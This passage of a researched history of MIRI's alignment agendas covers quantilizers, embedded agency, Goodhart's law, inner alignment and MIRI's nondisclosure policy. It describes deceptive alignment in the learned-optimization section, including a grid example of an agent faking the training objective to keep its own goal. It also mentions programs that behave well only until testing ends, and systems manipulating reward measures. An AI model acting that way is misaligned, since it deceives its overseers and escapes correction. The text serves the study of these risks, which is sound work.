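This limits the harm the system can do, even if nobody has told it what counts as harm. Let p(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total trusted probability of q, so it divides each one's probability by q to make the new total 1. All other actions get a probability of 0. For every action, therefore:

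Q(a) ≤ p(a) / q

This also holds for an action on the boundary, because the quantilizer keeps only part of its probability. Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of the action, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a) × c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of the trusted distribution. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution.

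Taylor's paper uses the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trusted distribution contains 1,000 equally likely trading plans. The most profitable one causes a crash that costs other people $1 billion, and the rest are harmless. Choosing at random has an expected cost of $1 million. A system that maximises profit always picks the crash. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses at random among the 100 most profitable plans, so it picks the crash 1% of the time and has an expected cost of $10 million. This is ten times the expected cost of choosing among all the plans, because the only harmful plan is among those it keeps. If that plan had ranked below the top 100, the expected cost would have been zero.

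A smaller q gives better results on the task but a weaker limit on harm. At q = 0.01, the average harm can be up to a hundred times that of the trusted distribution, while at q = 1 the system follows the trusted distribution itself. Taylor justifies the method by showing that no other strategy balances reward and harm better in the worst case, where the only assumption about the hidden harms is that trusted actions do little harm on average.

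The main difficulty is finding a suitable trusted distribution. If the task is to cure a disease, the ordinary actions of careful researchers may be safe, but the best tenth of them will probably not include a cure. The limit also weakens if a system quantilizes each step of a plan separately. With q = 0.1, a disaster that requires three particular steps in a row could become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as under the trusted distribution. A quantilizer also still ranks actions by a utility function, and *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* describes later work on agents that don't use one.

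Taylor used similar algebra in her work on ambiguity. She supposed that a system's beliefs are wrong but give each possibility at least 1/k of the probability that correct beliefs would give it. The true expected loss from any way of acting is then at most k times the loss the system expects. Early results suggested that, at least in some learning tasks, a system could do fairly well under this assumption and avoid catastrophes.

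### What carried over from 2014

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and two others published another list, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The first four were the technical advisers who had reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy. Taylor and colleagues credit Christiano with many of the initial ideas for their agenda. The new agenda was therefore much closer to what MIRI's critics were working on than the 2014 agenda had been.

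This table is based on MIRI's chart comparing the three documents, with corrigibility and utility indifference added from the agenda itself. Many of the matches are rough.

| 2016 problem | 2014 agenda | "Concrete Problems" |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | Ambiguity identification | Robustness to distributional change |
| Robust human imitation | None | None |
| Informed oversight | None | Scalable oversight |
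| Generalizable environmental goals | Ontology identification | Avoiding reward hacking |
| Conservative concepts | None | None |
| Impact measures | Domesticity | Avoiding negative side effects |
| Mild optimization | None | None |
| Averting instrumental incentives | Corrigibility, utility indifference | None |

All three problems that the 2014 agenda lists under error tolerance have a successor in 2016, but only one of its eight reliability problems does. Decision theory, logical uncertainty, Vingean reflection and naturalized induction have no counterpart in the new agenda or in "Concrete Problems". Two value-learning problems, operator modelling and normative uncertainty, are also missing from MIRI's chart. Safe exploration, the problem of how a system can learn about its surroundings by trial and error without doing damage, appears only in "Concrete Problems".

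MIRI explained the contrast by the way each agenda selects problems. The 2014 agenda starts with the least understood long-term problems, because they will probably need the most work and are most likely to change how researchers see the whole field. "Concrete Problems" starts with the long-term problems most applicable to present systems, because these are the easiest to connect to existing research. Safe exploration ranks high for applicability, since it comes up constantly in current systems, while naturalized induction ranks high when the least understood problems come first.

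Both principles are about where to begin, so two people who agreed on how important each problem is could still choose different principles. The preference for the least understood problems also conflicts somewhat with MIRI's 2014 test of tractability, because researchers usually need to understand a problem fairly well before they can break it into questions they can work on now. In practice, MIRI seems to have looked for the least understood problems that researchers could still start working on.

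Taylor and colleagues chose broader and less explored topics than "Concrete Problems" and spent less time on ways to extend existing research, but they tied their problems to machine learning much more closely than the 2014 agenda had. They considered both other agendas valuable.

### A re-ranking or a hedge?

In 2016, MIRI gave error tolerance and value specification higher priority without lowering its opinion of the older work. It still maintained that alignment would be much harder without a formal theory of reliable reasoning.

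The change is easier to explain as a hedge between forecasts. Taylor thought her three assumptions plausible enough to deserve "about as much attention" from the AI community as the most likely alternatives. A reply to Soares's EA Forum post *MIRI update and fundraising case* calls the agenda's scenario "relatively pessimistic", because it leaves little time for alignment research and assumes AI systems will be no more principled than current deep learning. MIRI also used the word "hedge", but for its decision to pursue all eight directions at once in case some proved unsolvable.

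At a public question session in October 2016, Taylor gave a further reason to prepare for AGI arriving early (MIRI 2016). If AGI comes soon, researchers will do less safety work in total before it arrives, so each extra contribution counts for more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI has a 30% chance of coming early, after 200 researcher-years of safety work, and a 70% chance of coming late, after 2,000. One more researcher-year adds 0.5% to the total in the early case and 0.05% in the late one. Weighted by probability, the gain is 0.15% for work that helps only in the early case and 0.035% for work that helps only in the late one, so work for the early case is over four times as valuable even though the late case is more likely. This calculation again assumes logarithmic returns, and it favours Taylor's agenda too strongly, because the 2014 agenda was supposed to help in both cases.

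MIRI might still have split its effort evenly because returns diminish or because different people suit different problems. Soares's explanation that new researchers had brought their own perspectives supports the second possibility. MIRI also hoped the new agenda would encourage machine-learning researchers to work on alignment. It could have had any of these reasons without believing that error tolerance had become more important than reliability.

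### Why the work shrank in 2017

According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, its senior staff had come to expect AGI sooner. Its researchers disagreed about dates, but on average they thought an earlier arrival moderately more likely than they had a year or two before. As a group, they still gave a medium-to-high probability to AGI not arriving by 2035. MIRI added that shorter timelines made AGI more likely to share features with current machine learning.

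On its own, this change should have increased the effort on Taylor's agenda, which MIRI had designed for that situation. Instead, Soares forecast only limited progress in the agenda's two main areas, based partly on how many hours researchers would spend on them and partly on how easy he expected progress to be. MIRI was starting other, unpublished lines of research. Taylor, the programme's leader, had also turned at least some of her attention elsewhere before she left. She had recently been working with Sam Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant on how a prediction method like Solomonoff's might give rise to parts with goals of their own. MIRI said that this problem didn't fit well into the categories of the 2014 agenda, and related it most closely to naturalized induction.

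MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that Taylor and LaVictoire had left, and that research priorities had "shifted somewhat" because of their departures and the arrival of four new full-time researchers. Taylor and LaVictoire were two of the three people who were supposed to spend most of their time on the agenda. The new researchers were Eisenstat, Marcello Herreshoff, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, of whom at least Benson-Tilsen and Demski already worked on agent foundations. By December, MIRI (2017) described its recent research as focused heavily on decision theory and related questions.

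MIRI gave its fullest explanation a year later, in *2017 in review* (2018). It still considered the agenda's problems "highly important" and returned to them regularly, but had so far found them "less obviously tractable" than its other work. It also reported that the researchers on the agenda had moved on to other projects, on good terms, and that this was the largest reason its spending differed from its projections. This is better evidence than Issawiki's claim that the agenda was cancelled, because it is MIRI's own account, which describes a reduction and gives tractability as a reason.

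The departures are very weak evidence of how important MIRI thought the work was, because a programme that depends on three people will shrink when two of them leave, however much the institute values it. MIRI's decision not to rebuild the programme is more informative, because MIRI wasn't short of money. It raised about $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times as much as in 2016, and spent just under $2.1 million. It used its new resources mainly to recruit for other research. MIRI evidently thought new researchers would be more useful on those projects, but it attributed the lower effort on this programme to tractability.

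That judgement rested on a short trial. Taylor and LaVictoire left about fourteen months after MIRI announced the programme, and writing up logical induction had taken some of that time. The review appeared more than a year after they left, so the problems may have looked less tractable partly because the people best suited to them had gone.

The outside assessment *2018 AI safety literature review and charity* found that most of MIRI's publications were still about agent foundations. Its writer had considered the turn towards machine learning a mistake, but concluded that the change of direction had been smaller than it first seemed.

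MIRI's plans still relied on the kind of system that Taylor's agenda was about. In its December 2017 fundraiser, MIRI said the most likely route to a good long-term future was for a well-run project to build a task-directed AGI with only the capabilities it needed, and use it to end the period of acute danger. But MIRI did not expect developers to be able to align most kinds of AGI after building them, at least not without delays of several years. So it wanted to steer them early towards designs people could understand, and it directed its own research at that step. This gave MIRI a reason to favour basic theory over methods for making current machine learning safer, even though its plan eventually required a safe task-directed system.

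## The 2018 regrouping under embedded agency

When Scott Garrabrant took over MIRI's yearly forecasts in 2018, he sorted the problems of the 2014 agenda under new headings. MIRI explained these headings that autumn in an illustrated series, which began on 29 October with *Embedded Agents* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018). The series covered four things nobody understood, even in theory, about how a learning agent in the physical world would work. Demski and Garrabrant traced all four to the fact that a real agent is part of the world it is trying to change.

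### A player outside the game and a robot inside the world

Alexei, the first character in the series, plays a video game. He affects the game only through a controller and learns about it only through a screen. For him the game is a function that turns button presses into pictures, and he looks for the presses that score best. He is clever enough to hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

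*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a paper version of the series, compares Alexei to AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined by adding actions and rewards to Solomonoff's predictor. Like that predictor, AIXI favours simple environments, giving an environment whose program is ℓ bits long a weight of 2^−ℓ. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI considers only environments that a computer can run. No computer can run AIXI, so it never considers a world that contains itself.

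Emmy, the other character, is a robot who lives in the world she acts on. She differs from Alexei in four ways, and each gives rise to one of the 2018 categories:

- She has no function to feed inputs into, because her choice is just another fact about the world. Decision theory asks how she can still choose well.
- She is smaller than the world, so she can't store an exact model of it. Embedded world-models is about how she can reason with models that fit inside her.
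- She can improve herself or build something more capable. Robust delegation is about making sure that the result still serves her goals.
- She is made of parts. Subsystem alignment is about preventing those parts from working against her or each other.

The four differences overlap. For example, Emmy can improve herself only because she has parts. A world much larger than she is may also contain copies of her, which makes it unclear where her own choice ends.

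### Decision theory and the ten-dollar bill

Suppose an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The agent is a program that knows its own source code, and it searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, it takes the $5.

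To see why, let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true. The second half is true as well, because the agent does not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true whatever follows it.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's own logic can prove this.
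4. By Löb's theorem, the logic then proves P.
5. The agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

The agent has made no logical mistake, and thinking longer won't help. An agent that uses probabilities has a similar problem. If it is certain it won't take the $10, the probability of any result given that it does take the $10 is 0/0, which is undefined.

Adding some uncertainty often fails too. An agent that almost always turns left may think it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, so it expects turning right to go badly. Designers could instead make the agent try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. It then learns what happens when it acts out of character, which can differ from the effect of acting that way regularly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The applicant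 might get away with a single random theft, but would not be hired if they were disposed to steal.

Demski and Garrabrant chose the problem because picking the larger sum is about as simple as a decision can be, and they still could not write down how an agent that knows its own program should reason about it. They were not predicting that future machines would take the $5.

Another of their examples connects the problem of making decisions to the problem of modeling the world. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card, showing it costs her nothing, while hiding it costs 25 cents if Bob then says 50%. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever she draws a high card. That policy costs her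 50 cents on average, compared with 25 cents if she never shows any card. Updateless decision theory tells Alice to follow the policy she would have chosen before drawing, so she hides even a low card. This works only if her earlier self could foresee every situation, which an agent much smaller than its world can't do.

### World-models that leave out the truth

A Bayesian reasoner starts with a set of hypotheses and shifts its trust towards those that predict well. If it initially gives a hypothesis one-eighth of its trust, it assigns any run of evidence at least one-eighth of the probability that the hypothesis does. Its total log score can therefore never fall more than log₂ 8, or 3 bits, behind that of the hypothesis, even if every hypothesis in the set is false.

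The reasoner's beliefs have no such guarantee. Suppose a coin is fair, but the reasoner assumes it lands heads either one-third or two-thirds of the time. Each head doubles the odds in favour of two-thirds, and each tail halves them. When heads are ten ahead, the odds are 1,024 to 1. If the tosses never end, the lead keeps swinging arbitrarily far in both directions, so the reasoner becomes almost certain of one false hypothesis and then the other, over and over.

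Beliefs can swing in the same way under logical uncertainty. No computer program can assign probabilities consistent with everything that follows from a sufficiently rich mathematical theory, so a reasoner that begins with computable probabilities and updates on each new proof starts without a correct hypothesis. Logical induction was an early attempt to do better.

Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction were separate topics in 2014 but shared a category in 2018 because in both, the agent is too small to hold the truth about its world in a usable form. Naturalized induction is also difficult because the agent's model is part of the world it describes. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road still under construction, whose builders will see the map and deliberately build something else.

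Their comparison with AIXI was informal. Seven years later, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and AIXI's inventor, Hutter, set out to state AIXI's commonly alleged failures precisely and prove that they occur. They concentrated on a variant that predicts its own actions along with its observations, instead of treating the actions as coming from outside.

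### Robust delegation and Goodhart's law

Robust delegation covers a person building an AI system, an agent relying on its future self, and an AI system building a smarter successor. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between these cases, because an embedded agent's future self is another part of its environment. For such an agent, building a successor that shares its goals is much the same problem as keeping its own goals stable.

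The original agent has to trust a successor whose exact actions it can't predict, and the successor has to serve an agent that understands far less than it does. Demski and Garrabrant compare the successor's problem to helping a toddler, who can seem to want almost anything if the helper asks the right questions.

An imperfectly stated goal becomes more dangerous as the successor becomes more capable. This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. David Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four ways in which this happens:

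- Regressional: the measure is noisy, so the highest score partly reflects lucky noise. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will be disappointed if he expects them to be as good as they are tall.
- Causal: the measure and the goal go together, but raising the measure doesn't raise the goal. Carrying an umbrella doesn't bring rain.
- Extremal: the measure follows the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. Suppose a drug relieves more pain at every higher dose that doctors have tried. A system that maximises the dose will go far beyond that range and may kill the patient.
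- Adversarial: an agent with different goals manipulates the measure.

Regressional errors are the easiest to correct. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, true values vary by about 1, but each measurement is either 10 too high or 10 too low. If true values centre on zero, a candidate that measures 10.5 is almost certainly worth 0.5, and one that measures −8 is almost certainly worth 2. An agent that chooses the highest measurement would pick the worse candidate, a mistake it can avoid by estimating the true values first. But such estimates are reliable only if the agent's hypotheses include something close to the truth, which an embedded agent can't assume.

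The four kinds of failure tend to appear in the order listed here as a system gets better at optimizing, so avoiding one is little reassurance that the system will avoid the next. Taylor's quantilizer limits extremal failures, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that a quantilizer has no special reason to build successors that also quantilize.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies the four kinds of Goodhart's law to reward models, which are trained to predict a judge's scores. Suppose informative answers tend to be long. A reward model may learn to favour length, and a system optimized against it will then produce longer answers that are no better. The researchers did not expect their experiments to capture adversarial failures, because their models were too weak to carry out adversarial strategies. They warned that their results might not hold for more capable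 systems.

Specifying an agent's goal better can remove its reason to seize control of its reward signal. In 2011 Daniel Dewey described an agent that uses its current standard of value to score each plan's predicted outcome. A plan to tamper with that standard scores badly by the standard itself. But if the agent's goal is to satisfy human preferences, it might still give people a drug that makes them want only the drug. Demski and Garrabrant describe the remaining problem as finding "stable pointers to value".

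### Subsystem alignment and the limits of testing

An agent that builds houses might create a part whose only goal is better stairs. If that part becomes powerful, it may sacrifice the rest of the house for the stairs. Designers can try to prevent this in parts they build on purpose, but a search through a large set of possible programs may find one with goals nobody intended. If this program understands how the search works, it may behave well only until testing ends.

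Demski and Garrabrant use a simple case to show why testing might not expose such a program. Suppose a safe program prints only 1s, and a single 0 is a catastrophe. Among all the programs of a given length that eventually print a 0, one takes the longest to do so. Anyone who watched a program of that length for longer than this without seeing a 0 could be certain it was safe. But as programs get longer, the time required grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. The proof rules out certainty from testing alone, but it doesn't show how often testing fails in practice, because it covers every possible program, including ones with extremely long delays that ordinary training may be very unlikely to find.

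### Where the 2014 topics went

MIRI described the regrouping by topic. This table also places the individual problems from 2014, mostly by assuming that each moved with its topic:

| 2014 topic | Problems named in 2014 | 2018 category |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | Naturalized induction, ontology identification | Embedded world-models |
| Logical uncertainty | Impossible possibilities, logical priors | Embedded world-models |
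| Decision theory | Theory of counterfactuals, logical counterfactuals | Decision theory |
| Vingean reflection | Vingean reflection, Löbian obstacle | Robust delegation |
| Error tolerance | Corrigibility, utility indifference, domesticity | Robust delegation |
| Value learning | Ambiguity identification, operator modelling, normative uncertainty | Robust delegation |
| Value learning | Multi-level world-models | Embedded world-models |
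| None | None | Subsystem alignment |

MIRI said only that most of its problems in Vingean reflection, error tolerance and value learning went to robust delegation, so a few placements may be wrong. It also kept an "other" category, mainly for progress on the 2016 machine-learning agenda, but put one of that agenda's problems, informed oversight, under robust delegation.

Subsystem alignment included work that had not fitted the 2014 agenda, such as the research on prediction methods that Taylor had been doing with Eisenstat and Garrabrant. The absence of subsystem alignment from the 2014 list therefore doesn't show that MIRI had considered the problem and judged it unimportant.

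### Demotion, unification or confusion

The table gives mixed evidence on whether MIRI demoted corrigibility and value learning. In 2014 they belonged to two of the three main challenges, and by 2018 they shared a single category, robust delegation, with Vingean reflection, which suggests a demotion. But Vingean reflection also lost its separate heading, despite its high progress ratings. Under the placements above, robust delegation also has eight of the fifteen problems from 2014, compared with five for embedded world-models and two for decision theory. It takes up about nine pages of *Embedded Agency*, more than any other category.

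There is a stronger case that corrigibility fell in the ranking. Demski and Garrabrant never say that it matters less, but they describe it in one sentence and give Vingean reflection, Goodhart's law and stable pointers to value a subsection each.

MIRI's record suggests that Vingean reflection, corrigibility and value learning are different problems to solve, since logical induction brought progress on the first that did little for the other two. This counts against another reading of the regrouping, that MIRI had recognised the three as one problem. Demski and Garrabrant's argument about future selves supports that reading, since all three concern how one agent can rely on another that is more capable. But they also describe all four categories of embedded agency as parts of one problem, so this kind of unity doesn't set robust delegation apart.

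MIRI's researchers explain that the categories follow what confused them. *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), the last post in the series, describes the research as "an intellectual puzzle" and not "an instrumental strategy". In most cases, the researchers are not trying to connect a research problem directly to a particular way an AI system might fail. They worry that people who build powerful systems with the wrong basic concepts will be in a bad position, and they doubt that ordinary work on more capable systems will fix those concepts.

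In the paper, Demski and Garrabrant call their four categories largely "a refactoring" of the 2014 agenda, a reorganisation of the same material. They also write that both lists came from asking which aspects of real-world optimization seemed most confusing. Their account is less direct evidence about 2014, because neither wrote that agenda and they substantially revised every version of their own work in August 2020. The account is compatible with the four tests of 2014 if the topics came from asking what was confusing and were then selected using the tests.

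This explanation fits the table best, because it accounts for the new category as well as the merged ones. It doesn't mean that the authors were indifferent to practical importance, since *Embedded Curiosities* also says that curiosity "isn't the ultimate reason" for favouring the research, and that most people working on such problems want to reduce the risk from AI. The authors call embedded agency as a whole very important and central, but they don't rank its parts.

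The paper puts the four categories in a logical order, in which each problem would remain even if the earlier ones were solved: how to model a world larger than the modeller, how to judge the consequences of actions, how to think about what people want, and how to get a system to act on it reliably. As with the three challenges of 2014, failure at any step would spoil the result, so this is not an order of importance.

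### Deconfusion as a rule for choosing research

In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) named this way of choosing problems "deconfusion", meaning work that lets people think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Once someone has resolved a confusion, other people can learn the result, as Soares illustrated with infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if someone subtracted infinity from both sides. By twenty he could think clearly about the subject because he had learned concepts worked out by mathematicians such as Georg Cantor. He was no better a mathematician than the best of 1700, who had been as confused as he was at ten.

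Under this rule, a result counts as progress if it lets people state or answer something they previously could not. Logical induction excited Soares for this reason, rather than for any particular theorem or algorithm in it. A few years earlier, nobody at MIRI could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims, and now they could. The rule also favours problems that block others, because Soares expected people to resolve some confusions only after others had matured.

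The ranking gives no weight to usefulness for current AI systems, for two reasons. MIRI believed that an advanced system built on principles like those used in 2018 would be too opaque to align in practice, even after major improvements in robustness. Soares also still believed that people could build such a system without the theory, as evolution produced human brains without any plan, so a working system does not prove that its builders have the right concepts. He applied the same rule to MIRI's new, unpublished engineering work, which he did not expect to be good at classifying pictures of cats.

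The rule differs from the 2014 test of tractability, which required concrete open problems. Soares writes that stating a problem precisely is half the work, so a topic can qualify before anyone knows what the questions are. He still argues that the work is tractable, but his reasons mostly concern the researchers and the timing: MIRI had succeeded at such research before, its staff had a taste for foundations, and machine learning was a lively source of ideas. The rule can also exclude an important topic because people already understand it well, so the degree of confusion is no better a measure of importance than the number of open questions.

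Soares accepted much of the objection that outsiders can't check whether MIRI has become less confused or merely feels that it has. He wrote that people would have to recognise progress mainly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations, and he guessed that most people outside MIRI would see no practical value in the work. Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, wrote that without the concept of deconfusion, MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane".

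Soares replied that MIRI's researchers had long-term models of which small achievements indicate progress, and that clear concepts eventually spread. He cited Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism, guided by intuitions he could not formalise, before James Clerk Maxwell expressed them in a few equations. His more recent example was the risk from AI, which he thought machine-learning researchers had begun to take seriously only after its proponents learned to state it coherently.

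This reply postpones the check and offers no interim one. People remember Faraday because his intuitions turned out to be right, and there is no similar record of researchers whose private intuitions led nowhere. Before Maxwell wrote his equations, Faraday had also discovered physical effects that others could observe. A better answer would be to record each confusion before trying to resolve it, so that outsiders can compare the result with the original question. Soares partly did this with his five open problems of 2015, but he admitted that he had explained his earlier confusions poorly in his academic papers.

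### From subsystem alignment to learned optimization

Subsystem alignment soon produced concepts that outsiders could judge. In its fundraiser, MIRI (2018) listed a forthcoming paper, "The Inner Alignment Problem", among its agent-foundations work. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), by the same five authors, came out the following June.

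Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for anything, so it isn't an optimizer. The process that trains a neural network is an optimizer, because it searches for settings that improve the network's score. If the resulting network also searches, with its own objective, they call it a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they use to mean "below".

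Outer alignment is the problem of making the training objective match what the designers want, while inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-optimizer's objective match the training objective. For example, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red may instead learn to reach red things. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it would then skilfully find the wrong targets.

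Training may favour such substitutes because they are easier to use. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of having children twenty years later. It is much simpler for the child to dislike pain.

The most worrying possibility is that a mesa-optimizer comes to understand the training objective without adopting it, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. In their example, an agent runs through a small grid five times. Its designers want it to reach corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. Only the first two runs are training, and if the agent goes to B in either, the designers' method changes its objective to A. An agent that knows all this does better by pretending to share the designers' objective. If it goes to B in the first run, it reaches B only once, but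 if it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its own objective and reaches B in the remaining three.

Deceptive alignment requires three conditions. The agent's objective must extend beyond the next update to its parameters, it must understand what training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. Hubinger and colleagues treat deceptive alignment as a form of adversarial Goodhart, in which the agent manipulates a measure, here its performance during training.

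"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines a mesa-optimizer in deep learning as the whole trained network, not a smaller agent inside it, so the word "subsystem" in the 2018 category is misleading. The new term was also meant to replace "optimization daemons", because that name made the systems sound too human.

The paper gives some support to Soares's claim that clear concepts spread, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* cites it when warning that more capable systems may learn to manipulate their reward models. But a citation shows only that other researchers found the idea useful. Behaviour alone can't show whether a network is a mesa-optimizer, because that depends on its internal workings. A model that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards might be deceptive, or it might have learned a rule that fails in new situations, like the agent that looks for red things.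 Hubinger and colleagues also say it is unclear whether a system needs an internal search to pursue a coherent goal. If it does not, a network could have a dangerous goal without being a mesa-optimizer.

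## The unpublished research programme and the nondisclosure policy, 2017 to 2020

While outsiders discussed learned optimization, MIRI did not publish its largest research effort. The effort grew out of separate ideas from Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Fallenstein had begun a forerunner around 2015. In its December 2017 fundraiser, MIRI (2017) announced that it would do more to try out ideas in software. It planned to hire about ten people over two years, mostly software engineers, and warned donors that most of what it tried would not work.

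### What MIRI disclosed

In November 2018 Nate Soares outlined the research but withheld the technical details. The most ambitious aim was to find a new foundation for optimization, as an alternative to gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks. In gradient descent, a program measures how wrong a network's answers are, works out which small change to each numerical setting would reduce the error, makes those changes and repeats. The method works on a wide range of tasks, but nobody chooses what the finished settings mean, so it is hard to find out how the network reaches its answers. MIRI wanted a method that applied as broadly and produced systems that people could understand and direct from the start, even if it was slower or harder to use.

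MIRI also looked for parts of thinking that people could make fully transparent. Early AI programs were easy to read because programmers wrote their rules and symbols by hand, but the programs handled anything outside those rules badly. Neural networks handle such cases better, but they work through patterns of numbers with no obvious meaning. Soares wanted transparency without going back to hand-written rules.

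The third theme was experiments on alignment problems "deeper" than any that people had yet put into a software environment. Soares did not say which problems. He came closest in a passage for possible recruits, where he asked whether there is a loophole-free way to limit how much optimization happens inside an optimizer. A limit with a loophole might miss, for example, a search that the optimizer had passed to one of its parts.

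MIRI wrote much of its code in Haskell, a language whose programs consist of functions in the mathematical sense. Every piece of a Haskell program has a type, which states what it accepts and returns, and the computer won't run a program whose types don't fit together. Type theory, the mathematics behind this, allows much more exact types, such as the type of functions that take a list of numbers and return the same numbers in increasing order. Any program of that type is also a proof that it sorts correctly. MIRI (2019) told applicants that experience with such types would be useful, so its engineers were doing something close to mathematics.

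Outsiders had little information about the unpublished research. Rob Bensinger posted the update for discussion in *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), where one reader, Charlie Steiner, wondered what an alternative to gradient descent could look like. He argued that a program that recognises cats has to be very complicated, whatever method produces it, and that a new method might at best arrange the complexity in reusable pieces small enough for a person to grasp. Another reader, John Maxwell, thought MIRI used "optimization" for two different things: finding the highest point of a mathematical function, and changing the world to suit one's preferences. If he was right, a better foundation for one might not help with the other.

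Soares presented the research as a new approach to MIRI's old problems, so MIRI was changing its methods much more than its opinion of which problems mattered. He wrote that anyone unexcited by logical induction would probably be unexcited by this research too. Some of his colleagues hoped that it would eventually give them a way to approach every basic problem of aligning a system for limited tasks, and none of them expected it to "die soon".

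### Why MIRI thought it could use engineers

Only an unusual kind of mathematician had been able to speed up agent foundations research. MIRI needed people whose research taste was extremely close to its own, because the work gave newcomers little indication of what to do next. Soares thought the new research gave them more guidance, because an engineer could build a system to test an idea and see whether the code passed the type checker or the proof went through. MIRI looked for people as capable as the best programmers at Google, but did not require a doctorate or experience in research or machine learning. It was still hiring for agent foundations, though "at a much slower pace", according to MIRI's 2018 fundraiser.

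This was a claim about tractability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that MIRI can find one suitable mathematician a year or five suitable engineers. A mathematician makes 1 unit of progress on agent foundations, and an engineer makes 0.4 units on the new research, so the five engineers together make 2. MIRI should then expand the new research even if a unit of progress is equally valuable in both programmes. If an engineer makes only 0.1 units, the five make 0.5, and the expansion is a mistake.

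Increased funding was another reason for the change. MIRI had once planned to level off at 13 to 17 research staff and a budget of $3 million to $4 million. It now expected to grow beyond that, and thought each new researcher would add roughly as much as the last. Since Soares considered the underlying problems the same, tractability and funding explain the shift without any change in the problems' importance.

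The hiring went nearly as planned. By December 2019 MIRI had eight more research staff than two years before, and a ninth was about to join, bringing the team to 20.

### The rule and its exceptions

Under MIRI's policy, most results would stay inside the institute unless it explicitly decided to release them. Soares wrote that such a decision would usually depend on a specific safety benefit that MIRI expected from the release. Even a result that seemed harmless could therefore stay internal if nobody could name a benefit of publishing it, whereas many researchers publish unless someone finds a danger. MIRI could also share a finding with other closed safety groups without publishing it in full.

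The rule reached well beyond the new programme. By 2020, MIRI reported, the bulk of its other research was nondisclosed by default too.

Evan Hubinger, who led the paper on learned optimization, negotiated an exception when he joined in 2019. In *What I'll Be Doing at MIRI* he announced that his research would be public by default, though he would still check it for harmful effects, because he wanted to work with the wider safety and machine-learning communities. Soares commented that if everyone involved in a research programme thought it should obviously be public, it should be, without any bureaucracy. But he warned that people in machine learning are so used to publishing that they often judge work safe too quickly, and he wanted researchers to feel comfortable deciding not to publish.

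### Four reasons for secrecy

MIRI wanted its researchers to think more freely, as well as to avoid helping others build dangerous systems. Soares had noticed that researchers, himself included, shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not thought through. Someone who expects to publish has to consider whether each idea might make AI more capable, and the answer can depend on what other people do with it five or ten years later. Researchers who consider only ideas they are sure are safe to share will miss those that are probably safe, perhaps including most of the good ones. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Under the new rule, they could tell colleagues first and judge the risk later. In the discussion under Bensinger's post, David Manheim recognised the problem from biosecurity, where talking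 about a defence can give an attacker ideas.

MIRI was also in a hurry, and Soares thought its researchers would get further if they did not have to explain half-formed ideas or defend their intuitions to a wide audience. He pointed to start-up founders who concentrate more easily when they work in secret, though he did not consider this a major reason on its own.

He also expected outsiders to lose little, because machine-learning researchers did not use logical induction in their work and people who had read MIRI's papers often badly misunderstood why it had done the research.

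That reason is in tension with the fear of helping capability research, because results that hardly anyone can use would do little to speed it up. The two are compatible only if the danger comes later, once someone has clarified a confused insight and others build on it. Soares used two analogies to explain why he could not rule this out.

### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

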